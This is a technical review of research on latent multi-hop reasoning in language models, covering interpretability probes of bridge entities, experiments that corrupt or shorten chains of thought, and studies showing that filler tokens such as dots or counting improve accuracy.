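Transformers can also learn to chain three or four facts without writing down the intermediate ones, but they need far more training. Yao, Du and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture on a world of 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher" (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, 2025). They counted a task as learned when the network answered more than 80 per cent of new questions correctly.

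| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16 million |
| Training questions in the smallest successful run | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Share of possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Each additional hop required about ten times as many training examples. This estimate is rough because Yao and colleagues increased the data in large steps and did not try fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions. The network's score on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3 per cent with 1 million training questions to 100 per cent with 2 million. In a smaller world with 10 relations, compared with two hops, three hops needed 5 times as many questions and four hops needed 20 times as many.

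The share of possible questions that the network needs to see in training falls as the chains get longer, so it is not simply memorising a fixed proportion of them. Longer chains require more training examples mainly because there are more ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples, even though each question still required four facts.

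Training the network on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, reduced the number of four-hop questions it needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less. Yao and colleagues found that the circuits for early hops formed first and that later stages of training built on them.

Patching showed that the network that had learned four hops performed them in order. Replacing the first intermediate entity had the most effect in layer 1, replacing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and replacing later entities had an effect in higher layers. Explanation 2 assumes that models look up facts stored in their weights this way, one hop at a time.

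Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L that k hops need in the worst case, assuming that the attention pattern does not depend on the entity in the question:

L ≥ k ÷ (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads. The bound grows in proportion to k, but it is very weak for real networks. With 16 bits per value, vectors of length 768 and 12 heads, it requires a second layer only when k exceeds about 1.18 million. The patching results are much better evidence that depth limits these networks.

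### A simple question that pretraining barely teaches

The networks in these experiments were trained on two-hop questions thousands of times. Ordinary text provides far less concentrated training in two-hop reasoning, and *Physics of Language Models* tested whether it is enough for models to learn the skill. The study trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on 1 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Some were transformers, and the others were recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

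Each prompt gives the birth years of three people. Three more sentences each introduce a new person born in the same year as one of them, and the model must give the birth year of one of these new people. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

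Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored more than 5 percentage points above that rate, at about 50 per cent. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no noticeable difference, and other wordings and attributes, such as cities or colleges, gave similar results.

Explanation 3 cannot account for this failure, because all the facts are in the prompt and attention can read them at any layer. Serial depth is also an unlikely cause. The birth years come first, so one layer could copy 1987 to the word "Ann" in the sentence about Bob, and a later layer could copy it from there to the question. The transformers had 24 to 32 layers, and they recalled a directly stated birth year almost perfectly in prompts of similar length. They had the capacity to answer, but pretraining had not taught them to use it reliably.

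### Why frontier models do better

Frontier models can answer many two-hop questions directly, and some longer ones, probably in part because of their scale. In the birth-year test, only the largest transformers did clearly better than chance, and frontier models are generally thought to be much larger and to have trained on far more text. Even Llama 3.1 8B had about 15 times as much training data as the biggest models in that study, though it is no larger than they are. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did better than chance at combining invented facts in a prompt in experiments by Balesni and colleagues, but those experiments differ too much from the birth-year test for a direct comparison.

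Larger training sets also contain more examples that combine facts. In the small worlds, results depended on whether a fact had served as a second hop and on how many two-hop examples there were for each fact. Many sentences probably give a country's capital or anthem while mentioning the country only indirectly, but few name the winner of a literature prize in the year someone was born. This would fit the SOCRATES results, where models did far better on country questions than on year questions. Nobody has counted such sentences in these models' training data, so the link is a conjecture.

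Developers may also have provided more of this practice on purpose. *Physics of Language Models* recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, since skills still missing when pretraining ends are hard to add later. Yao and colleagues found that teaching short chains first helps, which is consistent with that advice. Training on written reasoning might improve latent reasoning too, but none of these experiments tests that at the scale of a frontier model. In models that use recurrent depth, that is another possible cause.

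### From symbolic worlds to language models

Small worlds are useful for showing what is possible and for isolating causes. The model cannot have learned a shortcut from a stray document, and researchers can remove one kind of training example and see which ability disappears. Experiments on these networks have established that the intermediate fact is often present when the answer is wrong, and that supplying the second fact to the upper layers can correct the failure.

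The fine-tuning experiments of Balesni and colleagues fit this pattern too. Their models failed when both facts were invented, as on Test-OO, but had some success when only the first was invented, as on Test-OI, perhaps because the real second fact had already served as a second hop in pretraining.

Another fine-tuning result fits less well. OLMo 7B ranked the right answer near the top even when the second hop was an invented fact that had never appeared as a second hop in training, apparently because fine-tuning had stored such facts in the upper layers too. Pretraining may therefore give a large model more general ways of storing new facts than a small network learns from random facts, and the near-zero scores on Test-IO and Test-OO probably overstate the obstacle in language models.

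The models also get an unrealistic amount of practice. Zhang and colleagues cite a threshold of about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact for grokking, whereas a multi-hop data set based on Wikipedia has only about 0.5. To reach 7.2 with real facts, they had to select a densely connected part of Wikidata around 100 well-linked people. A frontier model's training data presumably cover some subjects this densely and many others much more sparsely, so its ability to chain facts without writing them down may vary by subject.

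## What is visible inside the model during a multi-hop question

In small networks trained from scratch, the bridge entity is often present long before the network can use it. Pretrained language models are harder to study because nobody knows exactly which facts they were trained to combine. Researchers have examined these models' vectors to see whether they contain the bridge entity, and altered the vectors to test whether the model uses it.

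### Reading the bridge entity with the logit lens

Applied to a middle layer's vector *h*, the logit lens gives:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

W is the matrix the model normally applies after its last layer, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A high probability for "Lennon" at a middle layer means that the vector already encodes a tendency to output that name.

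In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used this method on three sizes of Llama 2 and 45,595 two-hop prompts. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They measured the probability of the first token of his name at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Then they changed the phrase so that it no longer referred to him, replacing either "Superstition" with "Thriller" or "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of". If the model identifies Wonder internally, that token should be more probable after the original phrase than after the changed one.

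To test the second hop, they nudged the vector in the direction that raised the probability of Wonder's name fastest, then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts with the expected effect at the layer where it was most common. Chance is 50 per cent throughout.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
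|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is strong and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second is moderate and does not grow. With the song or its equivalent replaced, the first-hop test succeeded on more than 80 per cent of prompts for 18 of the 52 question types in the smallest model and 34 in the largest. The second-hop test reached that level for 10 types in the smallest model and 5 in the largest.

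Yang and colleagues suggest that the second hop's lack of improvement with model size could explain why larger GPT-3 models had no smaller compositionality gap. The gap did shrink with size in the later Llama 3 family, however, so this lack of improvement is not a general rule. The test may also miss some improvement because it records only the direction of the change, so a slight move towards the right answer counts as much as a complete switch to it.

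The first-hop figures need some caution too. In the 7B model, the effect of replacing the song peaked in the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's prediction for the next word. The singer's name could naturally follow "the singer of 'Superstition'", so some of the effect may come from ordinary next-word prediction.

For the 7B model, both tests succeeded on at most 46 per cent of prompts. If the tests were independent, with success rates of 71 and 64 per cent, both would succeed 45 per cent of the time, so the overlap adds little evidence that the two hops form a single process. Results were much better for some types of question, particularly those with a country as the bridge entity, such as naming the president of the country that has a given anthem.

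### A bridge entity that forms too late

Biran and colleagues wanted to locate the layer where each entity first appears. The logit lens often misses entities in early layers, so they used Patchscopes, which has the model generate text from one of its own vectors. They recorded the vector at the word "Imagine" and ran a second prompt containing three names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung), followed by the placeholder "x". They replaced the placeholder's vector with the recorded one and let the model continue the text. If the model wrote "John Lennon", the recorded vector contained enough information for the model to name him.

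A success means that the model can extract Lennon from the vector, which makes it plausible that it also does so while answering the question. But the test is lenient, because the researchers inserted each vector into every layer in turn, sampled three continuations each time and counted a success if any continuation was right. A vector inserted into a low layer also passes through more layers than remained in the original run, so the model may do some of the extraction during decoding.

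The study compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew both facts separately. The table gives the share of cases in which the bridge entity was found at the end of its description. The number in brackets is the average layer where it first appeared. The last two columns give the share of failures that back-patching could correct, depending on where in the prompt it was applied.

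| Model | Layers | Bridge found, correct answers | Bridge found, failures | Corrected at the description | Corrected at the final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 66% | 56% |
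| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 63% | 62% |

In four of the six models, the bridge entity was about as easy to find in failures as in correct answers, contrary to explanation 1. When the models answered correctly, the final answer usually appeared later than the bridge entity, at the last word of the prompt. It first appeared around layers 14 to 17 in the smaller models and around layer 31 in the largest.

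The failures differ more in timing. In four of the models, the bridge entity formed later, on average, when the answer was wrong. Biran and colleagues also looked for the layer where information from the description first reaches the final word, partly by blocking attention between the two positions and checking whether the output changed. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity formed around layer 9 and the transfer began around layer 10. When it failed, the transfer began around layer 7, before the bridge entity formed around layer 12. Two other Llama models show the same reversal, but Llama 2 13B and the Pythia models do not. The test for transfer was also looser for failures, where any change in the generated text counted, and this could make the transfer look earlier than it was.

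Back-patching tests the timing directly by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one. It corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures. The procedure adds no outside information, because the vector comes from the model's own failed attempt and the prompt and weights stay the same. The model only gets another pass through layers it had already used. This suggests that the intermediate fact arrives too late, rather than that the network cannot hold it. If the failed run had lost Lennon altogether, copying its later vectors into earlier layers would probably have helped little.

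The success rates are upper limits because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs. Biran and colleagues report no control with unrelated vectors. Dai and colleagues also tried many pairs in their fine-tuning experiments, and unrelated vectors accounted for a substantial part of the improvement there. Back-patching can help diagnose failures, but it is not a usable method because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

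Some of the corrected failures may have begun with the first hop. In Llama 2 13B, the successful patches at the description mostly used vectors from low layers, where the first hop takes place. Biran and colleagues think these patches gave the model a better chance of finding the bridge entity. At the final word, the best patches moved vectors from high layers to low ones. This gives the second hop more layers to run in and access to facts stored in lower layers, so explanations 2 and 3 both fit.

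Results from Llama 3 70B help separate these explanations. When the model failed, the bridge entity appeared around layer 29 of 80, leaving about 50 layers for a single lookup. This fits explanation 3 better than a literal shortage of layers, if the entity was complete when Patchscopes first found it.

The successful patches also count against a strict form of explanation 4, but it may still hold for poorly practised facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* reports that, in a small network, replacing the bridge entity's own token with the result of the first hop failed completely on unfamiliar combinations.

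### Swapping Texas for California

To test whether later layers use the bridge entity, researchers can swap it for another one by activation patching.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, as it answers a multi-hop question. In the main example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without writing "Texas".

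A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million features that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand to produce an attribution graph, a simplified diagram of the computation.

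In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A second route leads to "Austin" without the Texas step, so the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. Filters that sort questions into those with shortcuts and those without don't account for this, because a model may combine both routes in one answer.

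An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, but left the features for producing a capital largely unaffected. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features mostly intact but made the model answer with something other than a capital.

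They then replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The shortcut was evidently too weak to keep the answer at Austin. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, notably those that replaced Texas with something other than an American state.

The swap is much more direct evidence that the model uses the intermediate step than a readable name is, but it comes from a few chosen prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the mechanism. The California features might also carry some information about Sacramento, in which case the researchers would have inserted part of the answer along with the intermediate step.

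### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model works through a chain in order, each bridge entity should appear before the entities that depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on questions with two, three and four hops. They applied Patchscopes to questions that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, or Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. The table shows the average layer where the first bridge entity became readable at the end of the opening entity's name, and the average layer where the final answer became readable at the end of the question.

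| Model and question | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-hop questions, the answer tended to appear in an earlier layer of Llama than the first intermediate entity, a pattern called layer-order inversion. In individual cases where both were readable, the answer came first in 37 per cent of two-hop questions, 46 per cent of three-hop questions and 70 per cent of four-hop questions. A strictly sequential process should not produce this order.

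Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many candidate facts early and selects among them later. MLP layers bring up facts about the entity at its own position. At later positions, the accumulated context brings up further facts, possibly including the answer, before the model has resolved the intermediate steps. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the most suitable candidate. The probability of the answer *eₙ* is the sum over several routes:

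P(eₙ) ≈ P(chain) · ∏ P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ) + P(direct) · P(eₙ | direct) + other routes

The first term follows the chain, with each entity depending on the previous one and the relation *r* between them. The second recalls the answer directly from the context, which the researchers compare to intuition. On this account, a written bridge entity helps because it is a strong cue for recalling the answer, and back-patching helps because it strengthens recall in the early layers. The success of back-patching is therefore consistent with both this account and a strictly sequential one.

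The researchers tested the direct route by damaging the vectors at one position and layer and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, damage to early layers near the end of the question lowered that probability more than damage at the opening entity did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. Both results would be expected if the model used the direct route. In Llama, damage near the end of the question had a much smaller effect than damage at the opening entity.

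The two parts of the evidence therefore come from different models. In Llama, the answer clearly appears before the first bridge entity, but these early answers seem to have had little influence on the output. GPT-J depends more on early recall, but on average its answer never appeared before the first bridge entity. Weaker models may rely on guesses that fit the context, while stronger models may make such guesses without depending on them. This is a conjecture, since the evidence covers only two small models.

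Early decoding is also an unreliable way to order the steps. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce near-random text from shallow layers. This text often names common entities such as countries and cities, which may match an entity in the chain by accident. After they removed the least relevant 90 per cent of the decoded texts, the answer's lead on Llama's four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the filter. Pure noise would put the answer first only about half the time, so it does not explain the 70 per cent by itself. But some answers are easy to guess. If a question asks for a continent, a vector near the end of the question can favour "Europe" before the model has identified anything else in the chain. A case counted as correct if the model answered the full question and all its parts correctly, which does not exclude such shortcuts.

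An entity may also be present long before a given method can detect it. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tested five models that handle both text and images on sixteen questions, such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on. At the last word of the description, a method that turns an internal vector into a picture recovered the unnamed concept (here, an elephant) in at least two thirds of the questions in every model. Three methods that translate vectors into words ranked the concept among their top ten words at that position in at most four questions per model. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to show that the order in which two entities seem to appear can depend on the method.

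The order is clearer in small networks trained only on chained facts. In the network of Zhang and colleagues, the bridge entity is already readable at layer 5, and the probability of the answer starts to rise only after that layer. Pretrained models learn from far more varied text and have more ways to reach an answer, so they may follow this order only some of the time.

### Swapping unspoken steps in newer models

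Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provide a better test of order, because they change the intermediate step and the answer separately. Their method, the Jacobian lens, corrects the logit lens for the way that the encoding of concepts changes between layers:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The matrix J records how a small change to the vector at a given layer affects the last layer, at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. The lens therefore finds concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it is not about to do so. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, and the researchers can swap two of these directions without changing the rest of the vector.

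For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens has only one direction per token and may capture a concept incompletely, so a failed swap does not show that the model ignored the intermediate step.

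They also tested whether swapping "spider" for "ant" worked only because the direction for "ant" contained some of the answer, "6". If so, the swap should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers themselves. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer. The model apparently used the concept before it had computed the answer, as a sequential process requires.

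Calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 requires a longer chain of steps, giving 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, all three numbers began to rise in the lens's ranking at about the same time, but they reached the top in the right order, and 49 got there only in the final layers. The early rise resembles the broad recall that Liu and colleagues describe, while the later ordering looks like step-by-step work. The model may therefore not use the numbers in the order they first appear. If so, an answer that is readable early may still have been calculated step by step.

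In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, an outside researcher found the swaps compelling but considered a rival explanation in which the model never performs a second lookup. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might work out "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel, then add the two to get Paris. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely for the Claude models because the intermediate swap works earlier.

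The rival explanation may fit some other models. When the reviewer's team repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept on multi-hop facts, and the arithmetic result did not replicate. The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy, with many pairs as closely related as France and Paris, and that errors in the replication or the model's weaker abilities may explain the failure to replicate the arithmetic result. Until someone repeats the test with less closely related facts, the evidence that the steps happen in sequence is much stronger for Claude than for language models in general.

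The form of the bridge entity also matters in these models. Gurnee and colleagues made a second estimate of each intermediate concept by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply it. They split this estimate into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The expressible part made up about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the expressible part fixed. Later layers therefore use the part closest to what the model could output in words, so the strict version of explanation 4 fails for familiar concepts in these models.

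In a separate test, the researchers swapped a concept named in the prompt, such as France, for another of the same kind and asked for various facts about it. The swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Direct scores on SOCRATES followed a similar pattern and were much higher for country questions than for year questions. The model may handle numbers in a form that fewer lookups can use, or the lens may be worse at finding them.

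### How much room the unspoken steps take

The Jacobian lens also gives a rough measure of how much a model holds in this usable form. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each vector with as few of the lens's word directions as possible, stopping when further ones helped no more than random directions. They typically needed about 25 in the middle layers. The number of separate ideas may be smaller, since several directions can describe one concept. The figure also describes typical text, not the most a model could hold. Even so, a single bridge entity should fit easily, which leaves only the milder version of explanation 1, in which many results crowd one another out.

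To find out which tasks depend on these concepts, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were almost unaffected, so the intervention had not simply broken the model.

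Gurnee and colleagues ran the same test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the directions did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They conclude that writing puts on the page what the model would otherwise have to carry internally. Writing can evidently replace some of this internal work when the directions are removed. But writing also gives the model more sequential steps of computation, so the result doesn't show that an undamaged model writes because it lacks room internally.

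## Changing the written text: does its content matter, or only its length?

Researchers can alter the text a model writes instead of the network's vectors. If the model uses what it writes, replacing an intermediate result with a false one should lead to a false answer. If writing helps only by adding tokens, as explanation 5 proposes, a row of dots should work just as well.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

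Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried both kinds of change on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They then cut the chain short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the steps, or replaced the whole chain with dots.

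In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent from the false figure and chose a wrong option.

The model sometimes depended on its text less than this. The last two columns of the table give roughly the average share of answers that changed over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

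| Test | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, CoT | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The LogiQA results show that a model can follow written steps it does not need. Adding mistakes to the steps changed almost a third of the model's answers, yet writing the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Corrupting the text therefore tests whether the model uses the steps, not whether it needs them. On seven of the eight tests, writing a chain of thought changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions directly.

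Rewording the steps left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit did not depend on information hidden in the exact phrasing. The dots did not raise accuracy on any test, even when there were as many dots as tokens in the longest chain of thought, and they lowered it slightly on two tests.

In a related experiment closer to multi-hop questions, models split a question into sub-questions and answered those first (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023). Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did.

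Researchers still use the dots to judge whether written reasoning is genuine. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. But the model may not have used the text, or it may have used it and also been able to reach the same answer without it.

### Changing one number in a calculation

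In a multiple-choice test, many different mistakes can lead to the same wrong option. Arithmetic allows a stricter test because researchers can calculate the exact answer a false step should produce. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to write out long multiplication and to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum. With written steps, the model multiplied almost perfectly. A version trained only on final answers began to struggle with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

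The researchers then took chains for multiplying two four-digit numbers, replaced one number in each with a random one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one chain, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, it wrote 59,471, which is what the procedure gives with the wrong carry, instead of the correct 59,451. The continuation matched the predicted result in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74 per cent.

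In about half of the failures, the model took a shortcut. When it multiplies 7,967 by 1,000, it writes out the digits and carries one by one, but it can also copy 7,967 and append zeros. After the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9, the next digit changed as expected, but the result line did not. Many of the remaining failures were errors in adding or assembling the partial results. So in at least 13 per cent of all cases, the text contained an intermediate value that the model did not use.

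The model had learned this exact procedure from up to 90,000 examples per problem size, so its dependence on the written numbers comes partly from that training. The experiment shows that written values can work like variables in a program, but a general-purpose model may depend less closely on what it has written.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much of the text the model needs. Removing all the words and leaving only numbers and symbols did not lower accuracy. They then replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single vector, which the model produced after its last layer and received as its next input. Multiplication remained about as accurate as with full text, while accuracy on one size of grid fell by 9 percentage points. An intermediate result can therefore be a vector instead of a word, as long as it returns to the first layer. This fits explanations 2 and 3, and it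 also fits explanation 4 because the researchers trained an extra component to turn the returning vector into a usable input.

The model could do only a limited amount of calculation between one such vector and the next. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring grid entries, the model had to do up to three comparisons and additions per vector instead of one. It still managed this for one- and two-digit values, but its accuracy on larger values fell almost to zero.

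### What dots can add

With 300 dots, the longest chain of dependent computations in an 80-layer model is still 80 layers, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer. If the model instead writes 300 tokens of its own choosing, the chain can be about 24,000 layers long.

Dots help when a problem splits into parts that do not depend on each other. Pfau and colleagues constructed such a problem, called 3SUM. The input is a list of n short strings of digits, and the model must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens:

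xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10) for some three different inputs

A layer of attention compares inputs in pairs, so checking every group of three is too much for a small network to do at one position. Each dot can add up one pair and, in the next layer, check whether any third input completes the sum. The final position then only has to check whether any dot succeeded. More generally, a search over k items from n inputs takes about nᵏ dots, so the number needed grows quickly.

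Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters on this problem. With six inputs, the networks learned to solve it with or without dots. With 12 inputs, the networks with dots reached 100 per cent accuracy. Those without dots reached only 66 per cent, which is close to guessing, despite training for five times as long.

The networks were hard to teach, however. When every training example contained only dots, accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent, no better than answering immediately. The networks learned to use the dots only if they also saw examples that wrote out the sum of each pair. Examples whose later steps depended on earlier ones failed to help in eight of nine runs. Most written reasoning has such dependent steps, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

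### Newer models benefit from filler

The early tests on commercial models agreed with that expectation. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Kshitij Sachan reported that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from writing unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem. The null result from Lanham and colleagues is less informative than it looks, because on seven of their eight tests there was almost no gain for dots to reproduce. Real written steps raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on six of those tests and lowered it on the other. Only the algebra test could have shown a large effect of dots, and it showed none. Sprague and colleagues later found the same pattern across many more datasets, with written steps giving large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

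Greenblatt got a different result with more recent models when he put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer in tests of chained natural facts. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4's rose from 17 to 31 per cent on two-hop questions but only from 5 to 7 per cent on three-hop ones.

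The effect could be larger on individual questions. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76 and a cube has six faces, so the answer is lead, element 82. Gemini answered correctly 20 per cent of the time without filler and about 80 per cent with it.

Greenblatt also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. Counting to 300 raised its accuracy from 45.2 to 51.1 per cent. Telling the model that it has extra room to work might improve its answers by itself, so he varied the wording. Accuracy was 50.4 per cent when the prompt did not mention the numbers and 51.1 per cent when it described them as distractors. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting.

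Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Opus was the first to show a measurable benefit, so the earlier researchers were probably right about the models they tested. Nobody has established what changed in training between the two generations.

Repeating the question several times works about as well as filler, and better for some weaker models. It raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems by the same 6 percentage points. Repetition has one advantage over dots because a model processes text from left to right. When the model processes the opening words of the first copy, it has no access to the rest of the question, but by the second copy it can use the whole question to process every word.

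Repeating the question may help partly by making it clearer to the model what kind of answer the question requires, as worked examples do, and not only by allowing more computation. On sums of two recalled facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7 per cent without worked examples in the prompt. Repeating the question five times raised this to 84.7 per cent, and adding worked examples as well raised it only to 85.7 per cent.

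### What the model computes at the dots

Outsiders cannot inspect the vectors inside closed models such as Gemini, so Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public. They reused the sums and letter questions from their tests of these models without filler, and added a small system of equations, which requires no recalled facts. For example, if bec is 50 and cad is 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29? Starting from 50, the model must compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables.

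| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Two facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Letter of an unnamed capital or element | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations. The scores with filler come from the best-performing lengths, which inflates them slightly. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet processed the question. Numbers or letters helped less in scrambled order than in their usual order. Not every large model benefits on every task, since Qwen 3 480B gained 4 percentage points on the letter task but nothing on addition.

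A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, a successor trained for written reasoning, not to reason in words, and showed it examples with filler before the answer. When it followed the format, its accuracy on the equations was 28.7 per cent without filler, 39.2 per cent when it wrote 25 dots, and 45.8 per cent when it counted to 25.

The researchers used the logit lens to read intermediate values from the model's hidden states at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. If the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. The Jacobian lens gave nearly the same readings. An automated method ranked the words read from all the dots and had another language model interpret the list. This method recovered the intermediate values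 in 82 to 94 per cent of correctly answered questions.

The failures are direct evidence about explanation 1. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong, both facts were among the two most readable numbers in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent when it was right. The correct sum was almost never readable in the failures. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. The models had usually retrieved and held both facts but failed to add them. In questions about capitals, however, the name of the capital was harder to find when the answer was wrong, so some of those failures probably began with the lookup.

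Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses these values by swapping them between questions. At each position, a transformer stores vectors in a cache for attention to read at later positions. The researchers took two questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the cache at the dots in one with the cache from the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th but became the model's answer in only 6 per cent of cases.

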